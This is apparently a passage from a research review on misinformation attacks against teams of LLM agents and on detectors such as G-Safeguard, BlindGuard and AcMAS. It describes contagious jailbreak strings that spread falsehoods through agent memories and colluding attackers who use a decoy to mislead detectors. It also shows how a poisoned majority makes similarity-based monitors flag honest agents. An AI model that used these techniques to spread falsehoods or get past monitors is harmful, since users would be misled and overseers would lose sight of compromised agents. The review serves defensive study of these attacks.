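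False facts lowered accuracy more than false arithmetic did. Averaged over the five topologies, accuracy fell from 94 to 77 per cent on the factual statements and from 87 to 84 per cent on the mathematics problems. An agent can check a calculation by redoing it, but it can check an isolated fact only by looking it up, and the agents in these tests had no documents to consult.

As in the chatroom, the attacker and the honest agents influenced each other. On the factual statements, the attacker's accuracy rose by an average of 36 points in the second round and then settled near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The attacker therefore did not consistently present the honest agents with false claims, and one that held its position might have done more harm.

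The published version of *NetSafe* (2025) adds that larger teams are less safe, because accuracy eventually fell as the number of honest agents grew. It is unclear which layouts lost accuracy, because the starting figures it quotes for a star and a tree match those in its main results for a tree and a cycle, respectively.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a general ranking of layouts. It tested harmful web tasks, not false facts, and found no consistent pattern across models. With Qwen3-VL, the star had a harmful-task rate of 37 per cent, compared with 20 to 21 per cent for the chain and mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh was worst. With GPT-5.4, the rate was at most 3 per cent in any layout.

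### Why a falsehood can fade as agents retell it

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, gave each agent a separate memory, so a falsehood could spread only through conversation. They simulated towns of 6, 20 or 100 Llama 3 8B agents for 150 rounds. The agents discussed five questions about the town, such as which food truck is famous for its tacos. One agent's memory held false answers, and every other agent's memory held either the correct facts or a sentence unrelated to the questions.

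The agents talked in pairs. One asked a question, and the other retrieved the best-matching entry from its memory and replied in the voice of an assigned personality. The first agent stored that reply, and the two then swapped roles. In a fully connected town, called a "graph" in the paper, any two agents could meet. In a line, agents talked only to their neighbours. In a star, several lines of agents ran out from the centre.

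The attacker began with a method designed for a single agent's memory. It added a string to each false statement, optimised so that the retriever would return the statement for a particular question. This worked on the first listener but faded as agents retold it. If $m_i$ is the text that one agent retrieves for a question $q$, the next agent stores

$$m_{i+1} = \mathrm{LLM}(m_i, q)$$

The model answers in its own words, so it is unlikely to copy a meaningless string. The new version may still name the wrong food truck, but without the string it matches the question less well. In a test of six successive retellings, the original text scored high enough to outrank a correct memory. The second version could outrank only an unrelated memory, and later versions could not reliably outrank either. The text also became less likely to mislead a model that did read it, but this decline was slower,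 so the text stopped meeting the retrieval condition before it stopped meeting the generation condition.

To counter this, Men and colleagues added a further string that makes a model likely to copy the text instead of rephrasing it, so that the copy carries the retrieval string to the next agent. They tested each agent with multiple-choice questions and measured the percentage of the time it chose the attacker's answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the highest percentage reached during the 150 rounds. The table averages the ASR over towns in which 1, 50 and 99 per cent of agents held the correct facts.

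| Town | No attacker | Retrieval string only | Retrieval and copying strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 agents | 15 | 97 | 100 |
| Fully connected, 20 agents | 17 | 69 | 91 |
| Fully connected, 100 agents | 13 | 32 | 85 |
| Line, 20 agents | 13 | 21 | 44 |
| Star, 20 agents | 14 | 20 | 39 |

The values in the first column are above zero because agents without the correct fact sometimes guess the attacker's answer. When the agents were connected in a line, the retrieval string raised the rate by only about seven points. The attacker had at most two neighbours among the 19 honest agents, so the whole increase could come from misleading only those neighbours.

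The high rates in the fully connected towns do not mean that agents were passing the falsehood on, because any of them could meet the attacker directly. Partners changed every two rounds, so each agent had 75 partners over the simulation. If partners and questions are random, the chance that a given honest agent in a town of $N$ asks the attacker a given question at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5(N-1)}\right)^{75}$$

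This gives 95 per cent for 6 agents, 55 per cent for 20 and 14 per cent for 100. Allowing for lucky guesses, direct contact could explain most of the success of the retrieval string alone, but not the 85 per cent that the copying string achieved among 100 agents. In that case, the false text must have spread mainly through agents that had no direct contact with the attacker.

Other falsehoods may fade less. The strings were unlike ordinary speech, and the instruction to speak in character encouraged agents to reword them. A fluent claim that repeats the words of the question might survive several retellings, but the town tests did not include one. The agents also read only one memory at a time, so a false memory that ranked second had no influence. An agent that read several might still encounter it, along with the correct ones.

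### Attackers at the source

In all three simulations, the falsehood began with an agent that the experimenters had made an attacker. Yu and colleagues told their attacker to persuade the other agents, and Ju and colleagues trained theirs to argue. Men and colleagues did not ask theirs to persuade anyone, but gave it texts designed to be retrieved. None of these agents had been misinformed by reading a planted document among genuine ones. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of an attacker's persuasion on honest agents from the effect of a mistaken report by a fellow agent.

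In the tests that Ju and colleagues ran without persuasion training, honest agents still gave the false answer to between 19 and 47 per cent of questions, so a team does not need a trained persuader to spread a falsehood. But the source agent's error was built into its weights. An honest agent that had instead read one report about Tim Cook and four about Sam Altman might have mentioned the conflict, quoted its sources or changed its answer when challenged.

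This difference also matters for defence, because later detectors, such as the G-Safeguard system of Wang and colleagues, look for anomalies in the messages between agents, and an honest agent reporting what it has read may produce none. Later experiments on debate address the problem by giving false documents to agents not instructed to deceive.

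## PoisonRAG tests inside agent teams and the detectors built on them, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced a test that gives some agents in a team false documents and also tells them to persuade the others. They called it a memory attack on "PoisonRAG" data and used it to evaluate G-Safeguard, their system for finding compromised agents. Several later detectors were evaluated on the same test, so its design affects how their results should be interpreted too.

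### What the compromised agents receive

A team of agents has to answer a factual question. The experimenters choose some agents as attackers, put false texts in their context, and instruct them to answer from those texts and then convince the others. The honest agents receive only the question and instructions to answer it and then discuss it with the team. The agents exchange messages for three rounds.

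In the OpenAI example, three agents might read passages claiming that Tim Cook runs the company, while five others rely only on their training. The experimenters give the agents the passages without using a retriever, so the experiment does not test the retrieval condition.

Nothing in the attackers' prompt says that the texts are false, so they closely resemble misinformed agents, except that they are ordered to persuade. The honest agents have no documents of their own, though in a working RAG team they probably would. A detector could therefore learn to recognise any agent that argues from documents, whether or not its claim is false. Ruling this out would require a test in which some agents have genuine documents and the same order to persuade. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues, who built BlindGuard, report such a test.

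Wang and colleagues define a team's attack success rate (ASR) over all its agents, including the attackers. Miao and colleagues seem to leave the compromised agents out of the rate in their BlindGuard results. They always compromise three agents, and their PoisonRAG rates are all multiples of 1/300, which fits a count of the five honest agents in each of 60 teams of eight. If the three attackers counted and all gave the false answer, the rate would be at least 37.5 per cent, but the rates without a defence are 18 to 26 per cent.

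The attack success rate (ASR) in the tests by Wang and colleagues also includes ordinary mistakes, so it was already 7 to 17 per cent in round 0, presumably before the agents had exchanged any messages.

### PoisonRAG or PoisonedRAG

Wang and colleagues credit the PoisonRAG data to *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025), but that paper is about film recommendations. Its attacker changes film tags in the MovieLens dataset so that a recommender shows obscure films more often and popular ones less. The attack has no target questions or answers, so the paper cannot have supplied the false texts for a question-answering test.

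The texts appear to come from PoisonedRAG instead. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a sample record from the test. The record contains a question, its correct answer, an incorrect answer and a set of adversarial texts, which are the same things PoisonedRAG's attacker prepares for every target question. Wang and colleagues most likely confused two papers with almost identical names. Miao and colleagues repeated the citation, as did *INFA-Guard* (2026), which describes a later detector.

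The team test's results are not comparable with PoisonedRAG's original success rates, even if the planted texts are the same. PoisonedRAG tested models that had read the texts, while the team test measures whether agents that never saw them give a wrong answer after talking to agents that did.

### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard examines the team after each round of messages. It uses a sentence encoder to turn what each agent has written into an embedding, which becomes the feature vector $h_i$ of that agent's node in the graph. It also embeds the messages sent along each arrow to obtain a vector $e_{ij}$ for the arrow. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using those of its neighbours:

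$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{COMB}\Big(h_i,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{\psi(h_j, e_{ij}) : j \text{ sends to } i\}\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ combines a neighbour's vector with the vector of the connecting arrow, AGGR pools the results from all neighbours, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own vector. The network repeats this over several layers, and a classifier converts the final vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.

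Wang and colleagues trained the network on recorded conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. The network can learn to detect suspicious wording, suspicious disagreement with neighbours, or both. When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it removes the agent's outgoing connections, so no other agent reads its messages in the next round. This does not undo the influence of earlier messages, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may already have been misled.

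Wang and colleagues trained the detector only on conversations from GPT-4o-mini teams, but they also applied it to teams running on other models. The table gives the ASR on PoisonRAG in per cent, averaged over the chain, tree, star and random topologies.

| Model | Round 0 | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 45 | 16 |
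| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 44 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 36 | 14 |

The attack raised the GPT-4o-mini teams' error rate by only about seven percentage points above its ordinary level, and G-Safeguard removed most of that increase. G-Safeguard also worked well for Llama and DeepSeek, but much less well for Claude.

Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard could recognise attackers more accurately in Claude teams than in GPT-4o-mini teams, so missed attackers do not obviously explain the Claude result. Honest agents persuaded in an early round may have kept spreading the false answer after G-Safeguard cut off the original attackers. In the Claude chain, the attack success rate rose from 19 to 39 per cent between the second and third rounds with the defence running.

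Wang and colleagues do not state the size of the teams in the main test. In a separate test of prompt injection, they trained the detector on teams of eight and applied it to teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. In a team of 65, the detector cut the ASR after three rounds from 51 to 12 per cent.

### BlindGuard: learning from normal conversations

An operator may have no labelled attacks to train on, and a new attack may not resemble the old ones. Miao and colleagues therefore trained BlindGuard only on conversations without an attacker. For each agent, BlindGuard takes the embedding of the agent's reply, the average embedding for its neighbours and the average for the whole team, and a small neural network combines the three into one vector, $z_i$.

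The network needs examples of abnormal agents, so BlindGuard creates them by adding noise to the embeddings of randomly chosen normal ones:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i\rVert}$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the reply and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Miao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, which moves the embedding in a random direction by 80 per cent of its own length. During training, the network learns to give normal agents similar vectors, to give altered agents similar vectors, and to keep the two groups apart.

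In use, BlindGuard adds no noise. It gives each of the $N$ agents the anomaly score

$$s(i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. The score is minus the agent's average similarity to the whole team, including itself, so the agents least like the rest score highest. BlindGuard flags the three highest scorers and cuts their links.

Miao and colleagues tested it on PoisonRAG with GPT-4o-mini and three compromised agents. The table gives the ASR after three rounds, in per cent.

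| Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22.3 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Tree | 18.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Star | 26.0 | 1.7 | 10.0 |
| Random | 24.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

BlindGuard cut the attack success rate by more than half in every topology. G-Safeguard did better in three of them, as expected, since it was trained on labelled attacks. In the random topology, the two differed by one answer in 300.

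G-Safeguard loses its advantage on attacks it was not trained to detect. Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injection, then tested it on a memory attack built from CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. G-Safeguard's AUC was 60 to 64 per cent, and BlindGuard's was 73 to 79 per cent.

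### What a lower ASR says about detection

On PoisonRAG, BlindGuard's AUC was between 77 and 89 per cent, depending on the topology. The spacing of these figures suggests that Miao and colleagues calculated AUC from the three flags in each team rather than from a full ranking. If so, BlindGuard found between 71 and 87 per cent of the compromised agents. It always flags three agents, and exactly three are compromised, so it cut off an honest agent for every compromised one it missed.

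Cutting links can lower the ASR even when the detector flags the wrong agents. PREM, an anomaly detector not designed for agent teams, had an AUC of 61 to 62 per cent on PoisonRAG, yet it reduced the ASR to 6 per cent in the chain and 9 per cent in the star, slightly better than BlindGuard. Another detector, TAM, had an AUC of 52 per cent in the chain, close to guessing, and still reduced the ASR from 22 to 15 per cent.

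The likely reason is that a false answer has few routes through a chain or a star, so almost any cut may block one. In a star described by Miao and colleagues, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre. The false answer still stopped spreading, because the outer agents could reach each other only through the centre. In the random topology, which has more routes, TAM's cuts lowered the ASR by only one point.

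Such cuts also block correct information. Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on CSQA questions with no attack, and the teams' accuracy changed by less than two points. However, undefended teams already answered 90 to 100 per cent of those questions correctly, so the agents had little need for one another's information. Cutting off an honest agent would probably do more harm in a task where it holds information the others lack.

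Miao and colleagues also ran PoisonRAG with larger teams. The table gives the ASR after each round, in per cent.

| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, no defence | 15.9 | 23.2 | 29.5 |
| 20 agents, BlindGuard | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 50 agents, no defence | 5.7 | 16.3 | 20.9 |
| 50 agents, BlindGuard | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

If the ASR again covers only the honest agents, then without a defense about 5 of the 17 honest agents in the smaller team and 10 of the 47 in the larger team gave a wrong answer after three rounds. Three compromised agents thus affected a smaller share of the larger team but probably more agents.

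### When most of the team is poisoned

BlindGuard's score measures how much an agent differs from its team, not whether its answer is correct. In an invented example, a team of eight splits into two camps, with clean agents answering "Sam Altman" and poisoned agents answering "Tim Cook". Two agents in the same camp have a similarity of 0.9, two in different camps have a similarity of 0.4, and each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself.

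With three poisoned agents, a clean agent has four allies and three opponents, and a poisoned agent has two allies and five opponents. Their average similarities are

$$\text{clean: } \frac{1+4(0.9)+3(0.4)}{8}=0.725, \qquad \text{poisoned: } \frac{1+2(0.9)+5(0.4)}{8}=0.60$$

The poisoned agents are less like the team, so BlindGuard flags all three.

With five poisoned agents, the two values swap: the poisoned agents average 0.725 and the clean ones 0.60, so BlindGuard flags the three clean agents. With four poisoned and four clean agents, every agent averages 0.6625, so the score cannot separate them.

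Cutting these links would then make things worse. Miao and colleagues write that BlindGuard removes a flagged agent's links in both directions, but their formula removes only the outgoing ones. Under the formula, the three clean agents would keep reading the other five agents' messages about Tim Cook, but no agent would read the clean agents' replies about Sam Altman.

The learned encoder could behave differently from this example. Suppose the poisoned agents were no more similar to each other than to the clean ones. With all those similarities at 0.4, five poisoned agents would have an average similarity of 0.475 and three clean ones 0.60, so BlindGuard would correctly flag poisoned agents even though they were the majority. But agents that had read the same false passages would probably write similar replies, and BlindGuard trains the encoder to group abnormal agents together.

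Miao and colleagues also tested the score on raw sentence embeddings, without the learned encoder. For the memory attack on CSQA, the AUC was 71 to 75 per cent, compared with 73 to 76 per cent for the full system. The encoder made little difference there, which suggests that an example based on plain similarity is a reasonable guide. They did not test a team with a poisoned majority.

Poisoned agents are quite likely to be the majority when the whole team uses one knowledge base, since every agent may retrieve the same planted passages. If only one agent answers "Sam Altman" from its training, its average similarity is 0.475 and each of the others has 0.85, so BlindGuard would rank the only correct agent as the most suspicious. If all eight are poisoned, no agent stands out, but a detector that must flag three will still cut off three.

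G-Safeguard might not fail in the same way, because it can learn what an attacker's messages look like as well as how they differ from the neighbours' messages. But Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations in which some agents had false texts and the rest had no documents. That difference disappears in a team where every agent argues from the same retrieved passages.

These detectors are better suited to a falsehood that enters through one or two agents, such as the only team member with web access. Filtering retrieved texts before a model reads them and checking the source of a claim are more natural defences when agents share a knowledge base.

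### Unknown numbers and attackers who adapt

BlindGuard's main results also depend on knowing how many agents are compromised. Miao and colleagues set the number of flags to three because every test had exactly three attackers. An operator would not know the number of attackers, which might be zero.

In a prompt-injection test, apparently with questions from the MMLU benchmark, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 28 per cent across the four topologies when only two flags were allowed, compared with 22 per cent with three flags and 38 per cent with no defence. Underestimating the number of attackers by one therefore shrank the defence's reduction in ASR from 16 percentage points to 10.

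They also tried flagging every agent whose score passed a threshold of 0.5, which does not require knowing how many attackers there are. On the CSQA memory attack, this worked as well as flagging three agents in the chain and tree topologies. But in the star and random topologies, the ASR was 15 to 16 per cent with the threshold and about 9 per cent with three flags. The threshold must apply to a rescaled score, because under the printed formula three attackers with identical vectors in a team of eight could score at most 0.25.

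Miao and colleagues also tested a form of collusion meant to mislead the detector, in which one compromised agent draws attention by writing something irrelevant while its partners argue less conspicuously for the wrong answer. After three rounds, the attack success rate in the chain, star and random topologies was 17 to 19 per cent with BlindGuard, about 20 per cent with G-Safeguard, and 31 to 36 per cent with no defence.

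The trick made the attack less successful than the ordinary version, which had an ASR of 42 to 50 per cent on the same topologies without a defence. The colluding agents were also still a minority, and a group large enough to become the majority would not need a decoy.

In another test, the attackers knew the correct answer and imitated the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong one, to make their messages resemble those of the honest agents. BlindGuard's AUC was between 76 and 84 per cent, and the ASR was 21 to 28 per cent. These figures are similar to those for the ordinary attack, but Miao and colleagues do not report the ASR without a defence for this version, so the imitation may simply have made the attackers less persuasive.

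Both of these tests used prompt injection on CSQA, not PoisonRAG texts. Miao and colleagues' own error analysis is more relevant to planted documents. In one question, agents had to calculate the chance that a boy would have to hand in his homework when a substitute might be teaching the class. BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on the subject and added plausible reservations, such as saying that substitutes often collect homework too. It also flagged honest agents that calculated the answer in an unusual way.

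An agent that has read a planted report about Tim Cook may write a message that differs from a correct one by little more than a name. Sentence embeddings mainly reflect subject and wording, so the similarity between poisoned and correct messages could be much higher than 0.4. In the PoisonRAG test, the instruction to persuade may make the poisoned messages easier to distinguish than they would be in practice.

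### The same test gives different numbers

*INFA-Guard*, posted in January 2026, repeats the PoisonRAG test with a detector designed to account for agents that attackers have "infected". Together with the two earlier papers, it provides three sets of results for GPT-4o-mini in a random topology after three rounds.

| Tested by | ASR with no defence (%) | ASR with G-Safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 14.6 | 11.1 |
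| Miao and colleagues | 24.7 | 7.0 |
| *INFA-Guard* | 38.3 | 18.0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) without a defense varies between papers by a factor of more than 2.5, although they use the same model and type of topology and name the same data. Differences in the number of attackers, the density of the random links or the counting method could explain this. An ASR from one paper therefore doesn't show whether its detector is better than one tested elsewhere, and only comparisons within the same experiment are useful.

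*INFA-Guard* also reports the share of tasks in which the team as a whole withstood the attack, which rose from 63 to 83 per cent with G-Safeguard. This measure is closer to what a user cares about than the share of agents misled is.

### Later detectors and other places to look

Some successors still compare agents with their team. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes XG-Guard, which analyses messages at two levels of detail and flags agents that depart from the discussion's central theme. Like BlindGuard, it would presumably struggle if the poisoned agents set the theme. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates how communication would affect the team so that it can act before a harmful message spreads, which addresses the delay that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in G-Safeguard. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) keeps learning after deployment because attacks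 change, and it treats INFA-Guard as the strongest of the fixed detectors it was compared with.

Xu and colleagues argue that graph-based detectors often wrongly assume that malicious messages look malicious and that agents work in synchronised rounds. In many real teams, each agent acts when a task reaches it. Their detector, AcMAS, reads the model's activations, much as RevPRAG does for a single system.

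AcMAS first records activations from normal runs and averages them into a reference vector $\mu$. It then measures how far an agent's activation vector $h_i$ departs from this reference:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \left\langle \frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert},\ \mu \right\rangle$$

and flags the agent if $\delta_i$ exceeds a threshold. Because the reference comes from earlier clean runs, a poisoned majority would not automatically make the clean agents look abnormal.

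That protection is weaker in teams that work in rounds, because AcMAS updates the reference after each round, giving 30 per cent of the weight to agents it has just judged normal. If it missed a large group of poisoned agents, the reference would move towards them. Xu and colleagues tested teams with at most 40 per cent of agents under attack, so they did not examine this case.

Xu and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how accurately detectors flagged agents. AcMAS scored 0.94 in synchronised teams and 0.93 in unsynchronised ones, while the graph-based detectors scored 0.72 and 0.38. AcMAS also tries to repair a flagged agent by shifting its activations towards the reference instead of cutting its links. Teams completed 97 per cent of their tasks with this method and 83 per cent with detectors that isolate agents. Like RevPRAG, AcMAS does not work with most rented models.

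Two papers from August 2026 tested these detectors in different settings. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) applied G-Safeguard and BlindGuard to teams of agents that recommend products. This setting is closer to the work of Nazary and colleagues than to the question-answering test named after it. In most settings, BlindGuard only moderately reduced contamination of the agents that represent users.

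*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) addresses poisoned records in a team's persistent memory, including records planted by MINJA and AgentPoison. It points out that earlier guards for agent teams inspect only visible messages, and instead uses information about the stored records. One of its measures counts an honest agent's output as a successful attack only if the agent retrieved a poisoned record and then failed the task. This excludes many of the ordinary mistakes that the PoisonRAG test's ASR includes.

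In September 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* tested BlindGuard and other detectors on planted attackers and on unsafe behaviour that arose without one. In tests without a planted attacker, it judged the agent that gives the final answer. In tests with planted attackers, it judged every agent by whether the experimenters had made it an attacker. This second method fits misinformed agents badly, because an honest agent that repeats a false document causes harm but is not an attacker.

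## Honest teams in debate when some members have read false documents

An honest agent that has read a false document may drop its answer when the others disagree, or it may win them over. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tests which happens in teams without an attacker. The agents all follow the same debate procedure, and none is told to deceive or persuade. Some have a false passage in their prompt, and the rest have no passage. With one misinformed agent in a team of three, debate was never significantly better than a vote among agents that had not talked, and it was sometimes worse. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was usually better than the vote.

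### The false passages

The questions come from three benchmarks. Complex Web Questions (CWQ) contains factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. In ETHICS, the task is to judge whether most people would call an everyday action ethical. In WinoGrande, it is to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a false statement supporting a wrong answer and then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour and propaganda. The resulting collection, MINT, contains 10,278 passages for 1,142 questions.

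Becker and colleagues first gave the passages to single agents. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages and empty filler usually lowered it by at most 6 points. The false passage's style made little difference, so the debates used the plain false statement.

The debates also used only passages that two other models judged to support a wrong answer, which left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. These passages are unusually effective. On ETHICS, they lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 points for the rest. The debates therefore show what happens after a poisoned passage has misled an agent, but not how often poisoned passages mislead agents. The agents also did not use a retriever, since the passages were already in their prompts.

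CWQ is the closest of the three to question answering with RAG. WinoGrande's sentences describe fictional scenes, so statements about them are hard to call false. Only 27 of its passages also passed a test of whether they contradicted the right answer.

### Why debate has to beat a vote

Each team had three agents running on the same model, and one, two or three of them received the same false passage. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and each read the current draft answer and the recent messages. After three turns they voted, and a tie led to further turns. Under a second rule, called consensus, the team's answer was the last speaker's final answer.

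Suppose one agent has read the planted report about Tim Cook and the team answers "Sam Altman". This doesn't show that the discussion corrected the misinformed agent, because the other two would have outvoted it anyway. Becker and colleagues therefore compare each debate with an exposure-matched vote, in which the same model answers the question three times independently and the majority answer wins. The planted report appears in as many prompts as in the debate. RobustRAG similarly takes a vote over separately read documents within a single system.

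On ETHICS, one independent answer from Llama 3.3 was correct 89 per cent of the time without the passage and 33 per cent with it. With voting alone, three copies were correct 88 per cent of the time when one had read the passage, but only 35 per cent when two had. When all three had read it, voting did no better than a single copy that had. Copies of one model that read the same passage tend to fail on the same questions, so voting cannot cancel their errors.

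The table gives the percentage of ETHICS questions answered correctly, first by debate with a final vote and then by the exposure-matched vote.

| Misinformed agents | Llama 3.3 70B | GLM-4.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 90 / 89 | 88 / 89 | 89 / 87 |
| 1 of 3 | 81 / 88 | 78 / 85 | 73 / 85 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 / 35 | 60 / 39 | 53 / 39 |
| 3 of 3 | 43 / 32 | 44 / 20 | 43 / 30 |

With one misinformed agent, debate lowered scores by 7 points for Llama and GLM and by 12 for GPT-OSS. Only the GPT-OSS result remains significant after correction for the 72 comparisons in the study. Under the consensus rule, the losses on ETHICS were 15 to 20 points, and all three losses remain significant.

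The other benchmarks give weaker evidence against debate. On WinoGrande, debate ending in a vote scored 2 to 8 points lower than the exposure-matched vote. On CWQ, the difference ranged from 4 points lower to 1 point higher, and none of these results was distinguishable from zero. So on factual questions, debate with one misinformed agent brought no benefit but did no clear harm. Moral judgements may be more vulnerable because no agent can settle them by recalling a fact.

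When two or three agents were misinformed, debate raised the scores of GLM and GPT-OSS teams by 5 to 24 points across all three benchmarks. Llama teams gained on ETHICS, gained on CWQ only when all three agents were misinformed, and lost 7 points on WinoGrande. Even with these gains, a fully misinformed team answered only 43 or 44 per cent of ETHICS questions correctly, which is worse than guessing between two options.

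The gain in fully misinformed teams is puzzling because no agent had better information to share. The agents may have corrected themselves while revising their drafts. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote. The debate prompt included the passage in the description of the agent's role, while the prompt for independent answers gave it as information after the question. Having an isolated agent revise its answer with the debate prompt would separate the effect of discussion from these differences.

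### How the false answer moves

Becker and colleagues found no sign that a misinformed agent, which has a passage to argue from, persuades better than an agent without one. On ETHICS, an uninformed agent that disagreed with the misinformed one in the first turn adopted its answer in the second turn 20 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 50 per cent when the disagreement was with another uninformed agent. Part of this gap arises because an uninformed agent that disagrees usually has the right answer.

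The misinformed agent has more influence because it disagrees more often. Across the three benchmarks, it disagreed with a given colleague in 50 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for an uninformed agent. For example, a misinformed agent that disagrees 80 per cent of the time and wins 22 per cent of those disagreements would change a colleague's answer about 18 per cent of the time. An uninformed agent that disagrees 15 per cent of the time and wins half of them would do so only 7.5 per cent of the time.

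Speaking order also mattered. Colleagues that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer 24 to 62 per cent of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. The counting method may exaggerate this difference, because when the misinformed agent speaks first, the others read its answer before giving their own, and any that disagree have already rejected it once. When it speaks last, they do not read its answer until the next turn.

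The evidence is clearer for the consensus rule, because the last speaker decides the result. With one misinformed agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points for every model on ETHICS and for GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. This advantage came mainly from debates where the misinformed agent spoke last.

Discussion also changed the misinformed agent's answers. On ETHICS, it held the wrong answer 53 to 64 per cent of the time in the first turn and 31 to 47 per cent in the third. The rate among the two uninformed agents rose from 16 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent. Using the middle of each range, the team's average rose from 30 to 32 per cent. Discussion hardly increased the number of errors but spread them more evenly across the team. This matters because a majority vote among three agents can discard an error only when a single agent holds it.

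In a separate test with teams of five on WinoGrande, only 10 to 36 per cent of misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. An uninformed majority therefore usually won by outvoting the misinformed agents rather than convincing them.

### A warning before the debate

Becker and colleagues also added one sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that extra information might be unreliable and telling the agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18 points under voting. Under consensus, the gain reached 28 points.

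When the passage was true or absent, the warning's effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. But each test had only roughly 100 to 150 questions, so it could have missed a small real loss.

A verifier was less useful. This extra model call read the debate before the vote and listed claims that the question did not support. It changed between 2 and 25 per cent of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 or 8 points for two models. The agents had already settled on their solutions by the time its report arrived.

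### An agent that never yields

The misinformed agents in these debates often changed their minds. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one agent never does. The experiments use an agent prompted to be an attacker, but the mathematics applies equally to an honest agent that trusts its document completely.

They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people revise their opinions in a group. Let $b_i(t)$ be the probabilities that agent $i$ gives to the possible answers in round $t$, and $s_i$ its initial belief. In the next round its opinion is

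$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

The number $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly the agent holds to its initial belief, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight it gives its current opinion relative to its neighbours' opinions. The weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1, set how much each neighbour's opinion counts.

Suppose one of three agents always gives "Tim Cook" a probability of 1. The other two start at 0 and have no lasting attachment to that belief ($\gamma=0$). In each round, they give half the weight to their own current opinion ($\alpha=0.5$) and a quarter to each of their two neighbours. Their probability for Cook rises to 0.25 after one round, 0.44 after two and 0.94 after ten. It approaches 1 even though the stubborn agent is in the minority and has no special authority.

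A modest attachment to the initial belief ($\gamma=0.2$) prevents this takeover, and the two agents settle at 0.5. But if every agent were equally attached to its own initial belief, the team would find it harder to agree, even on the truth.

The model also predicts that a team converges on the average of its starting opinions if no agent has any attachment and influence is evenly balanced. In the ETHICS debates, errors similarly became more even across agents while the team's average hardly changed. An honest misinformed agent may therefore be closer to an agent with no attachment than to one that never yields.

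A stubborn agent's influence also depends on its position in the team. Abedini and colleagues calculate its share of the team's final average opinion, counting its own opinion in the average. In a team of six with $\gamma=0.2$, $\alpha=0.5$ and equal attention to all neighbours, the share is 72 per cent at the centre of a star, 40 per cent in a fully connected team and 29 per cent on the edge of a star. Adding agents eventually reduces the share to zero in the last two cases, but it never falls below 67 per cent at the centre of a star.

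Their experiments with six models produced the same order. They told the attacker to defend a randomly assigned wrong answer for ten rounds. The ASR measured how often honest agents went from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions that they all ended up answering correctly without an attacker. In teams of six, the ASR was 65 per cent with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33 per cent in a fully connected team and 24 per cent with the attacker on the edge.

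The equation also fitted the probabilities that the agents reported. $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was between 0.85 and 0.98 over all rounds. When Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, $R^2$ was between 0.77 and 0.97. However, opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well.

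### Trust based on past answers

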